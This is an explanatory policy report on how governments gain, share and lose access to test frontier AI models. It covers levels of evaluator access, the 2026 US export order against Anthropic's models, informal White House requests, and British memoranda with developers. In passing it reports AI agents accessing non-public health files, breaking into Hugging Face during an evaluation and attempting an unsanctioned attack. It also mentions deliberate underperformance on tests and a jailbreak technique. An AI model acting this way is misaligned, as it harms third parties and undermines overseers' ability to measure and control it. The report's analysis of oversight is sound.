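# Giving several governments access to frontier AI models: bilateral agreements, pooled testing, international inspectors or a treaty agency

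## What foreign access means and who can grant it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The company that trains it, called the developer, stores it as a file of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so most frontier developers keep them on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish their weights for anyone to download.

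The host state is the state whose law governs the developer. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the United States. Foreign access means any other government's ability to test a model or see non-public information about it.

Other governments have practical reasons to want access to frontier models. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, got into non-public files on an Australian health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September from an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

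### Why access takes two permissions

A foreign government can test a frontier model only if the developer gives it access and the host state does not object.

The developer runs the servers, issues the logins and can cancel them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Changing that would take legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an assessment of how outsiders check AI companies, describes third-party access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to sending queries.

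The host state can forbid foreign access by law or ask companies to withhold it. The United States did both in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary used export-control rules to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and its general-release counterpart, Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts the episode from the viewpoint of a British defence think tank. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the reason given was "Because they're American companies".

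Consent from the host state does not oblige a developer to share anything. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that when Washington dropped its request in October, American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration. They could still choose not to give AISI that access.

The European Union has a different kind of leverage because it can set conditions for selling in its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforceable powers under the AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93) (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). These powers bind the developer but not its host state, so an American company that received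 both a US order to cut off foreigners and an EU demand for access would have to violate one of them.

### What a safety institute does in a test

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name. Britain's AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Neither institute is large. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by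 La Nación.

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before the developer releases it to customers. Usually, the developer gives the institute's staff a login to a version of the model that runs on the developer's own servers. The staff send it large batches of tasks, often with Inspect, an open-source testing framework that AISI built and several other institutes use. Some tasks measure capability, such as whether the model can find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. Others measure safeguards by testing how much effort it takes to make the model do something the developer trained it to refuse. AISI's testers have got models to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks, and The Star reported that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. The developer can use the findings to repair its safeguards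 before release, and the government can use them to prepare its own defences.

A low score on such a test can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it has the ability but declined to show it, or that a filter between the tester and the model blocked the answer. Much of the argument about how deep access should go is about whether testers can tell these cases apart.

### Levels of access

The levels run roughly from shallow to deep:

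| What the government receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Published reports | What the developer chose to disclose about its own tests |
| Unpublished test results | Whether the public account left out failures, conflicting runs or weak methods |
| Queries to the released model | How the product behaves for an ordinary customer, with all safeguards on |
| Queries to a version with safeguards reduced | What the model can do when it does not refuse, which is closer to what a successful attacker would have |
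| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the tester's own data | Whether a little extra training brings out abilities that questions alone miss |
| A view of the model's reasoning and internals | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
| Information about training | Which dangerous subjects the model has studied, and so where to aim the tests |
| The weights | Whatever the government's own staff can work out on their own machines, without asking again |

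Most of the terms for describing levels of access come from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. The developer can let the tester learn more by providing a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, or by switching off the classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. It can also show the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer. Grey-box access also lets the tester do limited fine-tuning and see some of the numbers inside the model as it runs. White-box access lets the tester see all of those numbers and choose what further training should reward.

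Deeper levels of access help testers detect dangerous behaviour that they could easily miss by only questioning the model. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, but a product with millions of users would produce it regularly. If the developer also reveals the model's log-probabilities, the scores it assigns to each possible next piece of text, the tester can compute how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning similarly helps testers find hidden abilities, and Charnock and colleagues argue that it gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

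The order in the table is only approximate, because access to a model and information about it are separate. A government could have a full description of the training data but no login, or the reverse. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* puts training details, source code, logs and company documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The chain of thought is also easier to share than its place in the table suggests, and Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access.

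Only the last level gives a government possession of the weights. A developer can offer even white-box tests through a controlled interface or on its own premises, so that the weights never leave its servers. Any government can already get the last level of access to open-weight models by downloading them. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that can accept that lag can study cyber risk without anyone's permission, but the Institute's comparison doesn't show how large the lag is in other fields.

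### Before release, after release and during training

Access before release is the most sought after because the findings can still change what the developer does. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The length of access matters nearly as much as getting it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they follow the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They think that testing periods of up to about three weeks mostly reveal obvious flaws. Testers with so little time cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. If the testing period is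 longer, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the institute examined.

Testing a model after release comes too late to prevent harm it has already caused, but can still guide a country's defences. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September. Release can also come in stages. Anthropic had given the model only to a limited group of approved organisations, so ENISA got access after them but before the general public.

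Access during training means seeing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, or watching how the developer runs and monitors its own experiments. Events in 2026 showed why this access is needed. In July, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Examining a model in the week before its product launch does little about accidents of that kind.

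European law is unsettled on this point. The AI Act in principle exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October 2026 that specialists doubted whether it covered the incident. Under one Commission official's reading, the Commission would gain its powers only after a model escapes. The official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

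### Four designs

A bilateral agreement is between a government and a developer, or between two governments. Singapore's government signed one with Anthropic in October 2026 that covers technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The Straits Times noted that the agreement does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models.

In pooled testing, several governments test a model jointly or share one set of tests and results. The agreements are between government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute says that it and its Australian counterpart agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings. The ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science exists for this kind of cooperation. The developer still has to supply the model, as Anthropic did when the British and American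 institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, which the British institute reported in November 2024.

Rotating inspectors would be officials of several nationalities who take turns examining a developer at its premises or on its systems. The developer, the host state and every government that sends staff would have to sign an agreement. Hungary has proposed a similar arrangement, with EU safety teams inside the frontier companies. The nearest working example is private. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October 2026.

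A treaty-based agency is an international organisation that gets its right of access from a treaty the host state has ratified. The host state's own law then requires the developer to provide that access. The International Atomic Energy Agency works this way for nuclear material, through safeguards agreements with individual states. Frontier AI has declarations instead, such as the Paris call of November 2026, in which ten companies and six governments (Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) endorsed some independent testing of models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that neither the United States nor China had signed and that nobody had explained how enforcement would work.

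### Three tests for a design

Host-state withdrawal occurs when the host state ends, delays or narrows foreign access by order, request or pressure. Testing an access arrangement against this possibility means asking how quickly access would stop, what the foreign government would still have immediately afterwards, and whether the host state would face any consequences for its decision.

Leak exposure combines how likely an arrangement is to leak protected material with how much harm the leak would do. Protected material includes more than model weights. A list of methods that defeat a model's safeguards could do damage within hours, while details of a training recipe would mostly help a competitor.

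Political feasibility is whether every party whose consent a design needs would give it, and how soon. It depends on both the number of signatories and what each one fears. RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Findings that help an institute advise a company could also help an enforcement body fine it.

An arrangement that does better on one of these tests can do worse on another. If a government kept a copy of the weights in a guarded facility on its own soil, withdrawal would hardly hurt it, since the host state could block the next model but could not easily take back the current one. But leak exposure would be about as high as possible, because thieves would have a second building to break into and could leave with the whole model. The developer and the host state would almost certainly refuse to allow this. If the government's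 testers worked at the developer's headquarters instead, far less could leak and agreement would be plausible, but the host state could end the arrangement in an afternoon by cancelling visas.

Smaller choices involve the same trade-off. METR's arrangement with Anthropic excludes model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. The exclusions probably made the deal possible, but they also limit the questions METR can answer.

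### Who had access in mid-November 2026

Britain had the broadest access to frontier models that any foreign government had made public. On 12 October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements with developers. He added that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. His caution followed a September letter in which AISI acknowledged that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November that the interruption in access lasted 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted.

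The EU had legal powers, and in September its cybersecurity agency had access to one model. On 6 November, the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic another round of questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press.

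Other governments had less access. In October, Singaporean organisations could apply to use Anthropic's latest launched models for internal cybersecurity tests. Poland's NASK research institute agreed with OpenAI on 23 October to explore ways to evaluate AI systems and strengthen safeguards, according to *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

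Some private firms had deeper access than any foreign government had publicly claimed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and that the agreements allow assessors to receive checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires.

The US government had meanwhile become less open about its own testing. It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Associated Press reported that by 8 November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A foreign government that loses its own access can therefore learn little from US test results.

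Any such list is probably incomplete. The British government was asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI their newest models before release, and it replied that it gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

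## How a host state cuts off foreign access

In November 2026, Britain had only recently regained its access to American frontier models. Between June and October, the US government had interrupted foreign testing of these models at least twice, first with a legal order and then, according to press reports, with a request.

### June: the Commerce Department's order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the federal government before release. The government could have access to each model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Developers could decline, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

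Even a voluntary preview can delay foreign testers. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that, under the order, the government gets its 30 days before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners". A foreign institute that used to test alongside the Americans might now have to wait for them to finish.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations on 9 June, DW reported. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality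 at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

The order is well documented. Anthropic announced it, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)), and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

The reason for the cutoff is less clear. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, and that it understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also do. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on. According to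 another account, from a single source, a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that most of the public information at the time was second-hand and came partly from people with a stake in the outcome. A foreign government would have struggled to tell what had to change before the models came back.

Selected American organisations regained access first. On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every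 organisation on it was American. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company also said it would give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release.

AISI almost certainly lost access to both models during those 18 days. The directive made no exception for allied governments, Anthropic's shutdown covered all users, and the partial exemption of 26 June helped only American organisations. Neither AISI nor Anthropic announced a loss of access, so this is an inference from the terms of the order. The minister's statement to the House of Lords on 16 June covered only access before release, so it doesn't establish whether AISI still had the models that day. AISI did still have its findings from the weeks before the launch, when it, the US government and private testers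 spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards.

The European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos on 1 June, according to the trade news site PPC Land, and the order cancelled it less than two weeks later. ENISA did not start testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, 72 days after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Even after a government lifts such an order, a foreign agency may have to negotiate its access again.

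Institutes that had no access before the restrictions were also worried. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said in July that the US restrictions on Mythos had unsettled his counterparts in other countries. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul had asked to see relevant US government information before the US took similar action again (Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

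### September: access lost without an order

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that AISI did not get the model before its release and that comparable American organisations had received it. Based on that report, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

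On-the-record statements support the central claim. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to add international partners, as Stan reported. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter. Neither statement says who made the decision, and Anthropic gave no explanation.

At almost the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to an on-the-record statement by a Cabinet Office spokesperson in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. So there was no blanket ban on British testing in early September. If Washington was already insisting on testing models first, its agencies must have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release.

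The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test their models first. The request became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that it had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Politico relied on unnamed sources, including a senior administration official who defended the request and said that it "has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The request was very probably made, since officials on both sides confirmed it, but no one has published its wording or date.

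The practical loss differed between models. Opus 5.5 was on general sale, so AISI could still buy ordinary access and presumably lost only its head start and any version with reduced safeguards. Anthropic did not sell Mythos 5.1 to the general public, so AISI could not buy ordinary access instead.

### October to December: what came back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, said the government had been working with Washington to "retain" access, and so avoided admitting any loss. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

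The model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing.

Better evidence came on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). That is much deeper access than a customer gets, though the publication date does not show whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The evidence for Anthropic is thinner. AISI published an investigation on 23 October of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack, but Mythos 5 was the older model.

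The October reversal reportedly applied only to Britain. Other foreign institutes had little access to regain. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that AISI was the only non-American body to test the first Mythos in April. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 in September but not to Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal.

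The Telegraph wrote that Narayan lobbied for the change. According to NDTV Profit, he credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He warned about relying on other people's technology, and also said he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. He described no agreement that would stop Washington from making the same request again.

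### The legal lever

The June order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict what American companies send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and a company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

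BIS also has a much faster tool, the "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to list the item first or consult the public. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to.

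Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world. The letter covered British testers, although Britain is not one of the countries the second provision was written for.

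The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. An AISI employee in Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed a licence, just as a colleague in London did. Bringing foreign testers to the developer may reduce the risk of leaks, but it does not protect their access from this kind of order.

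### Is answering a query an export?

When a foreign tester queries a model on an American server, the weights stay on the server. Whether this counts as an export is disputed. Nobody had to settle the question before June because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had never treated access to a model as an export.

BIS's past statements favour the companies. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

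Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on the meaning of "release". BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release. A person who chats with Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though skilled people can reverse-engineer it into something like the source.

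The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can rebuild much of a model this way, selling access to it starts to resemble handing over the technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also raised the possibility that a single answer could count as technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The Harvard essay objects that the letter listed the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular answers.

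The companies seem to have the stronger argument for ordinary queries. Safety testing is a harder case, because the arguments against the order depend on how little an ordinary user sees. White-box access reveals far more, and a government that received a copy of the weights would hold the technology itself. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. The host state's legal case for blocking a foreign institute therefore gets stronger as the institute negotiates deeper access.

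Winning in court might not help for long either. Mayer Brown says BIS could put models with certain capabilities into a temporary category on its control list. That would replace a private letter to one company with a published rule for every company.

The June order ended before litigation could have made much difference. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, asked a federal court to strike it down (The Next Web, 2026), and the Commerce Department lifted it a week later. In a separate dispute, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to label it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge first blocked the label temporarily, then in late August held the measures against the company illegal (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Courts can therefore restrain the executive, and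 a temporary ruling can arrive well before a final one. But both plaintiffs were American companies, and a foreign institute would probably need such a company to sue on grounds that also covered the institute's access.

### Four forms of withdrawal

A legal order is the most forceful and visible way for a host state to end foreign access. The company has to obey it or risk penalties. But the order names an authority and usually becomes public, so companies can challenge it and allies know whom to contact.

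An informal request is much harder to challenge than a formal order. The September request became public only because officials talked to journalists. Companies can refuse, and Anthropic's chief executive had reportedly resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. But since June, companies have known what may follow a refusal. Kessler told Congress that those which did not follow the voluntary path now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. On 26 June OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government requested it, without being ordered to.

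A developer that wants federal contracts, or wants to avoid another shutdown, may withhold a model from foreigners without being asked. Mythos 5.1 may be an example, and British officials reportedly feared that American companies were falling into line with the administration. Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the government, which is equally consistent with a voluntary decision and an unreported request. A foreign institute can lobby Washington to drop a request, as Britain did, but if the developer acted alone, there is no request to drop.

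Classification works more slowly, because a foreign institute can keep its login and still learn less. The June executive order uses a classified benchmarking process to determine which models the voluntary framework covers, so an ally may not know whether the US government regards a given model as dangerous. If American testers then classify their findings, foreign institutes cannot compare results with them, and the developer may be unable to discuss the findings either. No public case from 2026 shows classification ending a foreign institute's access, so this is only a risk for now, while each of the other three methods has at least one probable example.

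### Does the form of an agreement make any difference?

A simple argument holds that no agreement can protect foreign access, because the weights, the computers that run them and the staff who understand them are all under one state's jurisdiction. That state can order the developer to stop helping foreigners, and the developer will obey regardless of what it has signed. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute came close to this argument in September when he called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

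The claim about location is mostly right. As Reddie points out, the weights of the leading closed models typically stay on American servers, and foreigners can use the models but don't receive the weights. Open-weight models are an exception. American developers may also start running more of their models abroad, and Chatham House mentions data centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. A government could seize or guard the machines on its territory, but it would still face US law, because the June letter also required a licence to re-export the models from one foreign country to another or to transfer them within one.

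Anthropic obeyed the export order on the day the letter arrived, while saying publicly that the government was wrong. The legal doubts about queries gave it no immediate protection, since a company that ignores an export order while waiting for a judge to rule risks penalties if it loses. A developer is less certain to obey a request, as the dispute over Fable suggests, but a foreign government cannot rely on it to refuse.

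A host government's order to cut off access overrides a developer's contracts with foreign customers. Solicitors Journal (2026) explains that AI vendors' standard terms often treat a government order as force majeure, an outside event that excuses the vendor from performing, while the customer usually still has to pay. Many vendors can also suspend the service whenever the law requires it. An institute that tests models under a voluntary agreement has even less that it can enforce.

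The claim does not hold in the same way for a promise by the host state itself. After the events of June, researchers at the University of Surrey advised countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of through commercial contracts. The US government could still break such a promise, and even treaties usually let a party withdraw. But it would be going back on its own commitment, and might have to give notice first. When it sends a letter to a company, it breaks no commitment of its own, because the company never had the power to make promises on its behalf.

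The argument's largest gap is its assumption that a government will use a power as readily when doing so causes serious disruption at home as when it causes almost none. The 2026 record gives some reason to doubt this. The June order took a product away from American customers, and the administration reversed most of it within three weeks. In September American users lost nothing, and AISI was still without Mythos 5.1 after 40 days. Two episodes cannot prove that disruption at home explains the difference, especially as Anthropic offered the government more cooperation around the time the June controls ended. But in June selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back four days before the government lifted the controls for everyone else, which also suggests that disruption at home mattered.

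Anthropic shut Americans out only because it could not quickly separate them from foreigners. After the order, the National Law Review advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals and to review their access controls. Once developers and customers can reliably identify foreign users, the next order can cut off only foreigners. A foreign safety institute is even easier to cut off, since it may use only a few accounts that are known to belong to it.

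The argument shows that an agreement can't guarantee access to the next model. It doesn't follow that all agreements are equally weak, because they can differ in how suddenly access ends, what the host state loses by ending it, and what the foreign government keeps.

### Three measures of robustness

Those differences supply three measures that apply to any design. Notice is the time between a foreign government learning of a withdrawal and losing access. Cost to the host state is whatever it gives up by withdrawing. What remains is the access and knowledge that the foreign government still has the next day. The events of 2026 score poorly on all three, though not equally:

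| Episode | Notice to AISI | Cost to the United States | What AISI probably still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | None reported | High, because American customers lost both models too and could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July | Findings from before the launch, and Anthropic's other models |
| Mythos 5.1 | None reported | Low, because approved US organisations had the model | Mythos 5 and its own earlier results |
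| September request | None reported | Low, mainly British test results and some goodwill | Ordinary customer access to models on sale |

Even short notice of a cutoff would help testers. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so seven days' warning would have covered an entire test of that length. One day would let testers save their outputs and finish the most important runs. The designer of an access agreement should look for a promised number of days' notice and check that the host state has made the promise, because a developer cannot give a week's notice of a government order that takes effect the same evening.

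A host state can cut off foreign access more easily when few people at home would object. In June a great many people could object, since Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions. If Washington cuts off only AISI, the complaints come mainly from abroad and from a few specialists at home. The United States also loses the help of an institute that is much better funded than its American counterpart and, in the view of Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has more overall capacity. That loss matters only if US officials want the British results, and the September request suggests that they were willing to wait for them.

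The value of what AISI would keep after a cutoff is the hardest to measure because it falls over time. Washington cannot take away AISI's own tests or its trained staff. AISI's findings about a particular model would stay true of that model but become a worse guide to the newest ones. In the tests published on 1 December, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had first offered in late June, failed every attempt to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, succeeded in every run it completed. The network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, an institute that had lost access in July and kept only the June model would have concluded by September that frontier models could not take over such a network.

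## Signing agreements with developers one at a time

Britain got access to American models by negotiating with one company at a time, and several other governments have tried the same. Such an agreement needs only the signatures of the government and the developer, so the host state promises nothing and can still object.

### From first contact to publication

Talks often start between ministers and executives. South Korea's science minister met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a summit in India in February 2026, and the ministry and the company signed a memorandum four months later, Digital Today reported. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, eight developers agreed to let Britain's institute check their models before launch. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported the next year that the institute had had trouble getting access. A summit promise does not settle which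 version the testers get, when they get it, or who at the company has to give them a login.

The parties then sign a memorandum of understanding, which states what they intend to do but is not normally legally binding. They usually need an enforceable contract to protect confidentiality, because the developer is about to show outsiders an unannounced product. The contract lists what is secret, which officials may see it and how long they must keep it secret. The institute needs protection too, because if the developer's engineers can read its test questions, they can train the next model on them, and a good score would then mean very little.

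The developer and the government then set up a secure connection. The developer opens accounts for named testers, and the two sides agree which computers may connect, what the developer records and who may read the records. Some governments are building their own facilities for this. The European Commission and ENISA plan a secure testing platform with the Commission's Joint Research Centre by the end of 2026, according to Techzine.

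Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) describes a British institute's test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The institute had the model attack a simulated company network in 32 stages, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in two of ten attempts.

The institute sends its findings to the developer, which can correct errors and, if there is time, submit a repaired model for another round. Finally, the institute may publish its own report, or the developer may summarise the results in the document it publishes with the model.

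### What the British memoranda promise

Britain's science and technology department has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the three is legally binding, so the developers are not obliged to submit any models.

The oldest is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). It is mostly about public services, science and the economy. On safety, the parties say they will continue their research collaboration through AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but they do not mention unreleased models.

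OpenAI made a looser commitment five months later. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to work on understanding and reducing risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. This memorandum also doesn't mention testing before release.

Google DeepMind went furthest. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and runs for 36 months, until about December 2028. But the memorandum does not define "priority", so giving AISI a login on the day a model launches might satisfy it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google LLC of Mountain View, California, signed the memorandum.

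None of the three texts specifies how long a test lasts, which version of the model the developer must supply, whether the institute may publish or whether notice is required before access ends. Each memorandum leaves room for separate binding agreements, which may include some of these terms.

AISI has had much more access in practice than the memoranda provide for. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023, two years before the memorandum. According to The Tribune, AISI referred in its September letter about Mythos 5.1 to "long-standing arrangements" with major developers. The memoranda probably record a working relationship that already existed, so a government that copied their wording should not expect the same access as the UK.

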